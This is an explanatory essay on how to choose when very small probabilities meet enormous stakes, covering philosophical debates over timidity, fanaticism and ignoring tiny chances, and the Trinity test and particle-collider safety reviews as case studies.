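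In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a sequel by Russell (2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. They discuss how far this would protect him from future muggings.

### A ceiling on happiness and a floor under suffering

Pascal could also deny that happy days keep adding value at the same rate. If he caps the value of any amount of happiness at a trillion times the value of one happy day now, the mugger's best offer has an expected value of one ten-thousandth of a happy day. The devil's tickets lose their appeal too, because once a ticket offers nearly the maximum value, the next can't be much better. If we rank gambles by expected value, we are timid if we put a ceiling on value and reckless if we don't.

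A ceiling on value makes it reasonable to refuse large risks for a better utopia. Suppose the best possible world is worth 1,000, an empty world zero, and our current world 990. No improvement could then justify more than a 1% risk of extinction.

A ceiling on value helps much less with the utopia gamble, where the safe world is worth only 10 and a ceiling of 1,000 leaves the break-even points unchanged. If hells can get worse without limit, then for any chance of hell above zero, some hell is bad enough to justify refusing the gamble.

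A limit on how bad suffering can be would prevent this. If nothing could be worse than minus a million, the gamble would be acceptable whenever the chance of hell was below roughly 1 in 1,000, no matter how many people the hell contained. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that there is a limit on the value of happy years, and they find a limit on the badness of suffering even harder to believe. An extra year of a terrible life doesn't seem to matter less because of the terrible years before it.

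They illustrate the problem with a coin toss:

- Option A gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails.
- Option B gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails.

If ten billion years are close enough to the ceiling, A is better, because the extra second of misery matters more than all the extra happiness. We can reverse the example to test a floor. Suppose the first option gives ten billion years of torture on heads, while the second gives 10^80 years of torture on heads but one more second of pleasure on tails. If ten billion years of torture are close enough to the floor, that extra second of pleasure makes the second option better. This seems a much worse result than choosing A, and few people who fear hell would accept it.

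These views lead to different choices:

| View | The devil's tickets | The utopia gamble | A certain year of torture, or a tiny chance of far more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value with no limits | Make every trade | Accept if the chance is small enough for that particular hell | Choose the certain year if the alternative is bad enough |
| Ceiling and floor | Stop at some point | Accept below a certain chance, whatever the hell | Choose the chance if it is small enough, however much torture it threatens |
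| Ceiling but no floor | Stop at some point | Accept if the chance is small enough for that particular hell | Choose the certain year if the alternative is bad enough |
| Minimise expected torture first | Make every trade | Refuse at every chance | Choose the certain year if the alternative is bad enough |

Setting a ceiling on value but no floor looks like a good compromise for a cautious person, and Russell shows how caution can lead to it. On a formula he discusses, a world with no lives scores −1, one happy life scores −½, two score −¼, and so on, so no number of happy lives reaches zero. One happy life for certain then has a higher expected score than a coin toss between none and two.

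Suppose our preferences shouldn't change when we learn about distant lives we can't affect. The same caution must then apply to worlds with more unhappy lives than happy ones, and their scores have to fall faster and faster. Under the same formula, one unhappy life scores −2, twenty score about −1 million, and forty score about −1 trillion. Starting from an empty world, no utopia, however large, would then justify much more than a 1-in-a-million risk of a world with twenty unhappy lives. But the twenty-first unhappy life would have to count for more than the first twenty together, which is hard to defend.

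### Lives saved in a raffle and lives in another galaxy

Beckstead and Thomas have further objections to timidity. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a winning raffle ticket will start a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to modify the machine so that it saves 10,000, but 1% of the time it will malfunction and save only 999. With a second modification, it would save 100,000 when it works and 998 when it malfunctions.

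Each modification seems a great improvement. After 1,000 of them, the machine saves 10^1,003 lives when it works and none when it malfunctions, and the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. Someone who accepts a timid theory could hold that the final machine is no better than the original. They would then have to reject at least one modification that saves ten times as many people in nearly every case where the machine starts, and at most one fewer person in the others.

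Timidity can also make our choices depend on places we can't affect. Imagine two possible states of the world, one with a 50% chance of being actual and the other a trillionth as likely. We can create a thousand happy lives in the unlikely state or a thousand trillion in the likely one. Creating lives in the likely state is obviously better, because it gives us a trillion times the probability of creating a trillion times as many lives.

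Now suppose that, in the likely state, another galaxy contains a thousand happy people whatever we do. If we count them, the first plan gives a thousand lives with a probability very slightly above 50%, and the second gives slightly more than a thousand trillion with a probability of exactly 50%. For some numbers of this kind, a timid theory must say that the larger population does not make up for the tiny drop in probability. The existence of the other galaxy would then change which plan we should choose, although neither plan affects anyone there.

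A ceiling can even encourage long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians believe that life has always been good but can't rule out a cover-up of a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling, so helping everyone alive adds almost nothing, whereas helping just a few people adds much more if the past was terrible. The inhabitants may therefore have to choose a policy that helps only a few people, and only if there was a cover-up.

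Nor is it enough to be more cautious in general: risk-weighted expected utility remains reckless unless utility has a ceiling.

### Arguments for taking the long shot

Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. He agrees that choosing the research seems wrong, but doesn't think we should trust that reaction much.

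People handle small probabilities badly. Wilkinson cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as with a 1-in-a-million chance. In another, many people rated an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. These studies suggest that we tend to treat small chances as zero, so anyone who feels that a 1-in-a-million chance of hell is nothing should also be wary of that feeling.

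The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that we live only once, so we will probably never win a bet with a tiny chance of success. Wilkinson grants that this has some force for choices about our own lives. But many people make moral decisions, and if enough of them take such bets, some will succeed. This reply is weaker for a single gamble with the whole future, because there may be no chance to repeat it.

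A more formal argument for recklessness uses a principle called stochastic dominance. It holds that one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching at least one. This principle is hard to deny, and it is compatible with caution about risk.

Suppose you can create one happy life for certain, or take a 20% chance of creating six. A distant planet will have no happy lives if your bet would succeed. Otherwise it will have one, two, three, four or five, each with a probability of 16%. The total number of lives on both planets is then distributed as follows:

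| Total happy lives | Probability with the sure life | Probability with the bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 16% |
| 2, 3, 4 or 5 (each) | 16% | 16% |
| 6 | 16% | 20% |

The bet moves four percentage points of probability from the worst total to the best and changes nothing else, so it is better when we count the distant planet. If the planet shouldn't affect our choice, the bet is also better when we leave the planet out. The same method, which *Tiny probabilities of great value* explains in general terms, works at any odds. For a 1-in-a-million chance, the method requires a prize of 1,000,001 lives.

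Wilkinson gives a related argument about the ancient Indus Valley civilisation. We know little about how well its people lived, and he shows that this uncertainty can lead a person who rejects recklessness to judge a risky option better than a safe one. Yet she knows that she would judge the risky option no better whatever archaeologists discovered. Wilkinson argues that she should adopt the judgment she would reach after the research now, without spending years on it. He finds her position more absurd than recklessness.

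### The St Petersburg gamble

Russell finds neither argument convincing, because both conflict with a gamble that recklessness makes possible. In a version of the St Petersburg gamble, we toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If it lands heads on the first toss, we create two happy lives, and each extra toss doubles the number. There is a ½ chance of 2 lives, a ¼ chance of 4, an ⅛ chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected total, which is therefore infinite.

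Every actual result is finite, though, so for someone who maximises expected lives, the gamble is better than any result it could have. Whatever she won, she would want to give it back and play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless people face gambles like this even if they reject expected value. Such people must deny one of two very plausible principles:

- If an option is better than every possible outcome of another, it is better than that other option.
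- If an option can never turn out worse than another, it is at least as good.

It can also cost them money. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes someone who holds a slightly improved St Petersburg gamble. She knows that once she sees her result, she will pay $100 to exchange it for an ordinary St Petersburg gamble. To stop herself, she pays $50 now to keep what she has, although she could have kept it for nothing by declining every offer.

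Russell uses the gamble to test the idea that distant places shouldn't affect our choices. Suppose people on Earth and on a distant planet each play a St Petersburg gamble decided by the same coin. Compare this with two slightly worse gambles that have the same odds but give one fewer life for each result. If we can judge each planet separately, the first two gambles must be better overall.

But we can connect the worse gambles with one extra coin toss. On heads, Earth's gamble gives one life, and the distant planet's gives twice the ordinary St Petersburg result, minus one. On tails, the planets swap results. Each gamble has the right odds, and their total always equals that of the two better gambles. So if only the number of lives matters, stochastic dominance contradicts the principle that we can ignore distant places.

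A weaker principle, which covers only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, avoids the contradiction and still supports recklessness. Russell doubts that we can justify the weaker principle without also justifying the stronger one. Wilkinson has since proposed restricting the stronger principle instead to cases where what happens far away is independent of our own gamble, and this also leads to recklessness without the contradiction.

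The Indus Valley argument has a similar problem, which arises with two independent St Petersburg gambles where the second always gives one more life than the first for the same number of tosses. Stochastic dominance makes the second better. But whatever result the second gamble gives, a reckless person would prefer the first gamble, still unplayed, to that result. By Wilkinson's reasoning about archaeology, she should conclude now that the second gamble isn't better. Recklessness therefore contradicts principles he used to argue for it.

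Russell thinks the debate is unsettled. In their most general form, these principles count against recklessness, but weaker versions count in favour of it. One set of weaker principles implies that we must be reckless about gains or losses, but not necessarily both. The formula with a ceiling and no floor satisfies them by being reckless only about losses.

### Endless hells

Reckless people have another difficulty if infinite outcomes are possible. They prefer a tiny chance of a large enough finite good to any sure finite good, and an infinite good would be better still. So they prefer any chance of an infinite good to any sure finite good.

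Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology. They could build a magnificent finite utopia or keep looking for a way to create infinite value, which they are almost sure is impossible. If they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search. Each failure makes them more certain that the search is hopeless, but never completely certain.

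The same applies to someone who is reckless about losses and believes that an endless hell is possible. She would accept any finite amount of torture for certain to avoid a 1-in-a-trillion chance of endless torture. A person who refused utopia because nothing could make up for one victim's agony would then allow billions of people to be tortured to reduce that risk slightly. In practice, reducing ordinary torture may also make endless torture less likely, so the two aims needn't often conflict. But her main reason for helping today's victims would be to reduce the remote chance of endless torture.

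Someone who doubts that recklessness is right may still have to be reckless. Some philosophers treat uncertainty about ethics like any other uncertainty and maximise expected utility across the theories they find possible. Beckstead and Thomas show that if one of those theories is reckless, and any theory's ranking of two options counts when no other theory ranks them the opposite way, anyone who takes this approach must be reckless too. A person almost certain that there is a limit to how bad suffering can be would then have to act as if there were none. Beckstead and Thomas note that she could avoid this by following whichever theory she thinks most likely.

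### When only the odds change

Most real choices slightly change the probability of an outcome that is already uncertain, rather than setting a certainty against a tiny chance. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, compares voting with staying at home to watch television for an hour. Your candidate may have about a 50% chance of winning whichever you do, and voting raises that chance very slightly. Choices about hell are usually like this too.

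A critic of recklessness might say that some changes in probability are too small to justify giving up a sure improvement. Tarsney proves that applying this rule consistently leads to circular preferences. Suppose the critic ignores changes of 1 in 1,000 whenever she could instead improve every outcome by one unit. She starts with a lottery of 1,000 equally likely results, each worth 1,001.

We offer to add one unit to every result if she lets the first of the 1,000 results fall by 1,001 units. She accepts, because the fall affects only one result in 1,000. We then make the same offer for the second result, the third, and so on. After 1,000 trades, every result has gained 1,000 units and lost 1,001, so she is certain to end up one unit worse off. A parallel argument applies to someone who always accepts a small increase in the chance of a terrible outcome to avoid a small sure loss.

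Putting a ceiling on value doesn't make the rule of accepting every good bet workable. If the future is already likely to be excellent, a sure improvement adds almost no value, because the total is probably near the ceiling anyway. Someone who follows the rule with a ceiling may therefore choose a tiny reduction in an already small risk of extinction over saving a life for certain.

These arguments prove that we must be reckless only with further assumptions, including that we can compare every pair of options, which Tarsney doubts. He suggests that people who dislike recklessness should allow for gaps in their preferences, so that rationality neither requires the long shot nor rules it out. A person with such gaps can treat her earlier choices as commitments, so after 999 of the trades above, she turns down the last one and avoids the sure loss.

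On Tarsney's view, one person could rationally refuse the utopia gamble at a 1-in-a-trillion chance of hell, and another could rationally accept it. The strict refuser wants more than permission to refuse, because she thinks taking the gamble is worse at any odds. A gap in her preferences would allow her to refuse, but it wouldn't give her a reason to tell anyone else to.

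## The first atomic test and particle colliders: how small a chance may be ignored

Physicists have several times had to judge whether an experiment might destroy all life on Earth, with no agreed rule for how small the chance had to be. The disasters they feared would have killed people, not tortured them, so a lexical view about extreme suffering gives no special reason to refuse such experiments. But anyone who thinks we may ignore a small enough chance of hell also has to decide how small is small enough, and these cases show how hard that is in practice.

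### Compton's three in a million

In 1942 a small group of physicists at Berkeley was discussing the atomic bomb when Edward Teller asked what the explosion would do to the air. If it made the air hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, which would heat more air, until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer took this worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan reproduces in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, took place on 16 July 1945. To relieve the tension, Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire.

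The well-known number comes from a 1959 article by the writer Pearl Buck. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, she reported that Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance of igniting the air and sea was below three in a million. The calculations supposedly put it slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

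Neither version is a reliable estimate of the danger. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the physicists' written analysis gives no figure for the probability, and no results from which anyone could calculate one. The physicists argued that burning air would lose energy faster than the reactions could supply it, but left open a "distant probability" that the fire might spread in some more complicated way.

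Bethe explained the figure in two ways. He wrote publicly that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance at all of igniting the atmosphere. In 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made up the figure. Kent doubts that Buck misunderstood, because Compton never corrected an article that made him look willing to risk humanity's survival.

If Kent is right, the number at least shows what risk Compton thought acceptable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Buck also quoted him as saying "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run the chance", which sounds like a refusal at any odds, even though he had a limit in mind below which he would go ahead.

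In 2025, according to press reports, the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate a comparable figure for the chance of losing control of a highly advanced system.

### What the collider reviews found

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people worried that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. But he added, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts, that the collisions might produce "strangelets", small lumps of a hypothetical kind of matter. He thought a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press took up the story. The laboratory's director then asked Wilczek and three other scientists for a safety report.

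Strangelets could destroy the Earth only if several unlikely conditions held. Strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would need a negative charge, and the collider would have to produce them. A lump would then have to survive slowing down in ordinary matter, and keep attracting and converting nuclei until it had consumed the planet. Most physicists found the theoretical case against the first three conditions convincing.

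The reviewers also wanted evidence that didn't rest entirely on theory. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, so if such collisions easily produced dangerous strangelets, we should see the damage. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, used the Moon's survival to calculate limits on the risk. Dar and colleagues, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, based theirs on the number of exploding stars that astronomers observe.

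The table gives the limits for RHIC's planned ten years, with the expected deaths that Kent's method gives for a population of six billion.

| Source of the limit | Highest chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths at that chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most favourable assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, main limit | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, less favourable assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
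| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true chance may well be zero. If the danger were at one of the limits based on the Moon, we would expect cosmic rays to have produced one dangerous strangelet there so far. The Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival can't rule out a danger of that size.

The scientists sometimes misread their own results. In the first version of their report, Jaffe and colleagues said a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but their limit works out at 1 in 500 million per year, which allows a high probability of destroying the Earth over that period.

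### Kent's 120 deaths

Kent thinks the authorities clearly wouldn't have approved RHIC if they had known it would kill exactly 120 people. A 1-in-50-million chance of killing six billion people also comes to 120 expected deaths, and anyone who is cautious about risk should think it at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. So the main limit on the risk can't show by itself that the experiment was acceptable.

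Alvaro De Rújula, who led a review panel for the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. His objection is understandable, because a 1-in-50-million risk of death is roughly an American's yearly risk from sharks, which hardly anyone worries about. The two risks differ in scale, however, since a strangelet would kill everyone at once.

Kent also compares the limits with British rules on nuclear waste, which allow about a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing a handful of people. To be equally strict about killing everyone, we would need a chance well below 1 in 10^15 per year. If we also count the 10^17 people who might otherwise live during the Earth's remaining billion years, the limit falls to 1 in 10^22.

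One could object that these standards leave out the benefits of physics, which might one day save many lives. Kent accepts that such benefits could justify taking some risk, but that would be a different defence from the laboratories' claim that the risk was negligible.

After Kent's criticisms, Jaffe and colleagues dropped their reassuring comments about the limits and relied instead on the theoretical arguments. They declined to say what chance would be acceptable. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, notes that they also conceded that the limits would fail if strangelets had certain unfortunate properties.

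The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN built near Geneva, revived the worry about black holes. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it with three arguments, each meant to work if the one before failed:

- According to several physical theories, tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once.
- A black hole that didn't evaporate probably couldn't shed its electric charge either. Cosmic rays would then have produced dangerous ones already.
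- A stable black hole without a charge would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left, or would already have destroyed dense stars that we can still see.

They didn't publish a probability, but Mangano mentioned figures below 1 in 10^40 in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A chance that small would meet even Kent's strictest standard.

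### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why we shouldn't take such numbers at face value. When experts calculate a chance of one in a billion, they are giving the chance of catastrophe if their argument is sound. To get the overall chance, we also have to consider what happens if it isn't:

chance of catastrophe = (chance the argument is sound × chance of catastrophe if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × chance of catastrophe if it is flawed)

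Suppose the experts put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that their argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is therefore about a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

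A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 1 and 10 papers in every 1,000 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The strangelet calculation by Dar and colleagues took about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 3-in-1,000 chance of at least one error.

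Mistakes can also come from the model or the underlying theory. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release 4 to 8 megatons of energy. It released 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, without knowing that radioactivity heats it.

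The RHIC review had a flaw too. If collisions often destroyed planets, only people on surviving planets could study the question, so our own survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005. Their corrected limit was reassuring, at below one in a trillion per year, but RHIC had already been running for five years before anyone knew that.

The least certain number in the calculation is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A flaw in the argument doesn't by itself make the experiment dangerous. Ord and colleagues admit that we have little idea what this chance is, so they work out how low it would need to be. If we would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think it would be overly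 bold to assume it is that low without a substantive reason.

A physicist might reply that the disaster was very implausible before anyone wrote a safety report. If a flawed report would leave us with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the second part of the sum is only 1 in 10 billion, or less than one expected death. The calculation therefore doesn't settle whether the LHC was too dangerous, because the answer depends on the chance of disaster if the safety report is flawed, which the report didn't include.

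Ord and colleagues consider the objection that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since we can't prove that this won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping it seems equally likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also allow for the chance that their own argument is wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is and we should accept the experts' estimate of one in a billion, the remaining 10% chance that they are right would raise the estimate to about one in 10 million.

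We should therefore rarely believe a claim that a gamble on utopia has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to hell. A very low probability threshold is also hard to use, because someone who ignores chances below one in a billion would need more than a single calculation to know that a new risk was that small. Independent arguments, like those in the LHC report, help because they would all have to fail for the risk to be larger than claimed.

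### Rules for ignoring small chances

Several philosophers have proposed treating small enough chances as zero, though for different reasons. Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton use the idea to give the coin-tossing St Petersburg gamble a finite value. If we ignore chances below one in a million, only the first 19 possible results count. Each adds one happy life to the expected total, so the gamble is worth about 19 lives instead of infinitely many.

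A ceiling on value would also limit what the gamble is worth, but Monton thinks this misses part of the problem. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) describes Monton's example of someone with 1,000 days to live, who can bet 999 of them on a version of the gamble that stops after 999 tosses. The expected payoff is 999 days, but the player has a 7-in-8 chance of ending up with fewer than ten days to live. Monton assumes that each day is worth the same no matter how many the player has, so a ceiling wouldn't explain why the bet seems foolish. He also uses the approach to explain why Pascal shouldn't give up his wallet in the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging.

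Petra Kosonen applies the idea of ignoring small chances to population ethics. Suppose a billion billion people might exist. Either they all get mediocre lives, or each has a one-in-a-billion chance of a great life and otherwise never exists. If we ignore a one-in-a-billion chance, each person is better off with the mediocre life. This seems to imply that a vast population with mediocre lives is better than a billion people with great lives, which many philosophers find repugnant. Kosonen rejects this inference because we may ignore each person's chance of a great life but not the group's, since it is practically certain that about a billion people will get one.

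Kosonen's distinction between individuals and groups affects whether we may ignore Kent's 120 expected deaths. Suppose a chemical leak gives each of six billion people a separate 1-in-50-million risk of dying. If we ignore a risk only when the chance of any deaths in the group is below one in a million, we can't ignore the leak, because someone will almost certainly die. But a collider disaster would kill everyone at once, so the chance of any deaths is only 1 in 50 million. Under the same threshold we could ignore the collider, although it causes as many expected deaths as the leak. Cautious people usually think that risking everyone's life at once is worse than imposing separate risks.

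Martin Smith's procedure combines a probability threshold with absolute priority for the gravest harms. He illustrates it with a drive to the pharmacy. You want painkillers for a friend's headache, but there is a 1-in-10-million chance that you will kill someone on the way. If lives have absolute priority over headaches, under the two-number rule you must stay at home. With a threshold of 1 in 5 million, you may ignore the possible death and go. Smith only permits people to ignore such chances, while Monton thinks that rationality requires it.

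Monton suggests setting the threshold for ignoring a small chance by starting from particular choices that seem rational and working back. Risk managers sometimes base it on the background risks that people already live with. Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed one such standard, which Kent calls the asteroid test. It treats an artificial risk of extinction as acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent objects that one danger doesn't justify adding another. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year couldn't defend itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

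### One risk or many small ones

As the case of the two defendants showed, we can often bring a risk below a threshold by describing it in more detail. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, imagines wanting to drill into a wall that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing asbestos. Half of the asbestos in such walls is blue and half is brown, and both are equally harmful. If the threshold is 1 in 15,000, the chance of releasing asbestos is too big to ignore. But the chances of releasing blue asbestos and brown asbestos are each 1 in 20,000, so we could ignore them both.

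Smith gives an example in which the obvious answer, grouping equally bad outcomes together, leads to an absurd result. You can cure someone's headache with a pill from a pile of 10 million, ten of which are poisoned. The threshold is again 1 in 5 million. If each poisoned pill would kill one person, the grouped chance of a death is 1 in a million, which is above the threshold, so you shouldn't hand over a pill. Now suppose the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two, and so on up to ten. These outcomes are no longer equally bad, so you consider them separately, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance, which is below the threshold. You may now hand over a pill, even though more lives are at stake.

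If we instead describe every possibility as finely as we can, the chance of picking any particular painkiller is also 1 in 10 million. We would then have to ignore every possible result of handing over a pill, leaving nothing to calculate.

Small risks also add up. If we run a one-in-a-million risk a million times, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. This is the agglomeration problem that Huemer raised about criminal convictions. A defender of thresholds can apply the threshold to the whole series of risks, but she then needs to know which risks the series includes. The physicists at RHIC, for example, would have to decide whether to count only their own ten years or every future collider as well.

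### Losing track of the risk

Treating a chance as zero also means ignoring differences that should matter. Barrington imagines a doctor who may ignore any risk of death below 1 in 500,000. An ordinary vaccine dose has a 1-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. Adding a chemical turns the dose bright pink and makes it a hundred times as likely to kill. Both risks are below the threshold, so the doctor has no reason to prefer the ordinary dose.

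Ignoring small chances can also violate dominance, the principle that we shouldn't choose an option that is sometimes worse than another and never better. Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson describe two actions that are equally good except in a situation that we may ignore, where one is worse. Someone who ignores that situation may choose the worse one. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, suggests calculating without the ignored possibilities first and then using the full expected value to break ties, so that no dominated action would ever be chosen.

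The tie-break would also lead the doctor to choose the ordinary vaccine dose, but only because the two doses are otherwise exactly equal. If the pink dose were a penny cheaper, a doctor who ignored both risks would choose it. Likewise, someone who ignored every chance of hell below one in a million would choose a utopia with a chance just under that limit over one with a chance of one in a trillion, if the first were slightly better.

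People who treat a chance as zero also have no reason to insure against it. In another of Barrington's examples, you have promised not to play the trumpet when your housemate is at home. He sleeps there on one random night a year, and you ignore chances below 1 in 350, so you start playing. A billionaire friend then offers to pay you $1 billion if your housemate is in, and asks for a penny if he isn't. You turn the bet down because you treat the chance that he is in as zero.

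For the same reason, a laboratory that treated the chance of a strangelet disaster as zero would have no reason to pay for precautions. Kent thinks that more theoretical research, and perhaps careful preliminary experiments, could have considerably lowered the upper limits on RHIC's risk. Someone can doubt that such a small risk should stop the experiment and still want to spend money on reducing it.

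### Abnormal outcomes instead of improbable ones

Smith thinks probability is the wrong thing to measure. He compares the drive to the pharmacy with a lottery in which someone puts an innocent person to death if a particular ticket is drawn. With enough tickets, the lottery is less likely to kill anyone than the drive is. Yet most people would make the drive and would never enter someone in the lottery, however many tickets it had.

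Smith explains the difference by whether the death would need a special explanation. If a short drive killed someone, something must have gone wrong. Perhaps the brakes failed or the driver fainted. If the fatal ticket came up, no special explanation would be needed, because one of the tickets had to come up. He therefore lets us ignore outcomes that are sufficiently *abnormal*, meaning that they would need a special explanation.

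This deals with the pills, because picking a poisoned one at random needs no special explanation, no matter how finely we describe the possibilities. It also implies that if a random draw decides between utopia and hell, we may never ignore the chance of hell, even if it is one in a trillion. Perhaps we may ignore that chance if hell could happen only because some well-tested theory was wrong. It is less clear whether we may ignore the collider risks. A strangelet disaster would need explaining, but a mistake somewhere in a 30-step calculation wouldn't be very surprising.

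The approach also has trouble with risks that add up. Under Smith's rules, "A or B happens" is only as abnormal as the more normal of the two. So if a fatal crash is abnormal enough to ignore on each of a million drives, we may also ignore the possibility of at least one fatal crash across all of them. If the chance is one in a million per drive, the chance of at least one crash is 63%. A probability threshold at least lets us count the combined risk once it becomes large.

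Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that we should never ignore the most extreme outcomes. Smith disagrees. He imagines choosing between two grocery shops when the road to one passes diplomatic buildings. A driver going that way is very slightly more likely to hit an important envoy and indirectly cause a nuclear war. If we had to consider this risk, it could outweigh distance and price, and Smith thinks it shouldn't. Many people will agree about the groceries, but it is less obvious that the same reasoning applies to deciding whether to start an experiment that might destroy the Earth.

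### How the rule can choose near-certain hell

Barrington argues that combining a lexical view with a probability threshold can lead to a far worse result than any of these. He targets a view that gives great lives absolute priority over mediocre ones and ignores chances below one in a million. He scores lives from −100 ("hell") to 100 ("heaven") and counts a life as great if it scores at least 80.

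He starts with two options. Option A gives a one-in-a-million chance of a life at 80, and otherwise no life at all. Option Z guarantees a mediocre life. The view prefers A, because the chance of a great life is just large enough to count. Barrington then changes the options in ways that should make Z more attractive:

1. He adds a possibility with a probability slightly below one in a million, in which Z gives a great life and A gives nothing. It is below the threshold, so the view still prefers A.
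2. He raises Z's guaranteed life from mediocre to just under 80. This is still not a great life, so A still wins.
3. In the ignored possibility, he changes Z's result to heaven and A's to hell, which makes no difference because nobody is counting that possibility.
4. In the most likely case, he replaces A's "no life at all" with hell. The view looks first at the chance of a great life, and that hasn't changed.
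5. He adds about a million more possibilities like the ignored one, giving each a slightly different outcome so that we can't treat them as one. Together they now have a probability of 99.9%.

| | A million ignored possibilities (99.9% in total) | One counted possibility (1 in a million) | Everything else (about 0.1%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option A | Hell | A life at 80 | Hell |
| Option Z | Heaven | A life just under 80 | A life just under 80 |

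Option A has a 99.9999% chance of leading to hell. Option Z has a 99.9% chance of leading to heaven, and otherwise leads to a very good life. On this view, A is still preferable to Z. Barrington then replaces the single person with an enormous population, and the ranking stays the same.

A person who fears hell will object to the fourth step, since she would also give priority to avoiding horrible lives. Barrington anticipates this: if a life counts as horrible at −80 or below, he sets A's result in the last column just above −80. None of the possibilities she counts then includes a horrible life, so A again ranks higher because of its chance of a great life, and she chooses it despite its 99.9% chance of hell.

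People who refuse the utopia gamble needn't give great lives any priority, but they face the same problem if they ignore small chances in this way. Suppose the million ignored possibilities still lead to hell under A and to heaven under Z, and in the remaining 0.1% of cases A is worth 11 and Z is worth 10. Someone who ignores the million possibilities compares 11 with 10 and chooses A. This happens with or without a lexical view, so the problem comes mostly from ignoring possibilities one at a time.

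She can avoid the result by applying the probability threshold to the total chance of hell. Barrington acknowledges that using total probabilities would avoid these problems, though he thinks it unclear how the details would work for great lives. For extreme suffering, a lexical view already groups together all outcomes beyond the severity threshold, so the 99.9% chance of hell would count. But she would still be indifferent between a total chance just below the probability threshold and a far smaller one, and would still see no point in insurance.

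Barrington's own proposal, Filtered Maximization, never treats a chance as zero. It first rules out any option that carries too much risk of violating a moral duty, whatever the benefits, and then picks the option with the highest expected value from those that remain. We can adapt it to the utopia gamble by ruling out any chance of hell above one in a million and setting *H* at 10 billion:

| Chance of hell | Does the gamble pass the filter? | Expected value of the gamble | Choice |
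| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | No | Not considered | Safe world |
| 1 in 10 million | Yes | About 0 | Safe world |
| 1 in 10 billion | Yes | About 999 | Utopia gamble |

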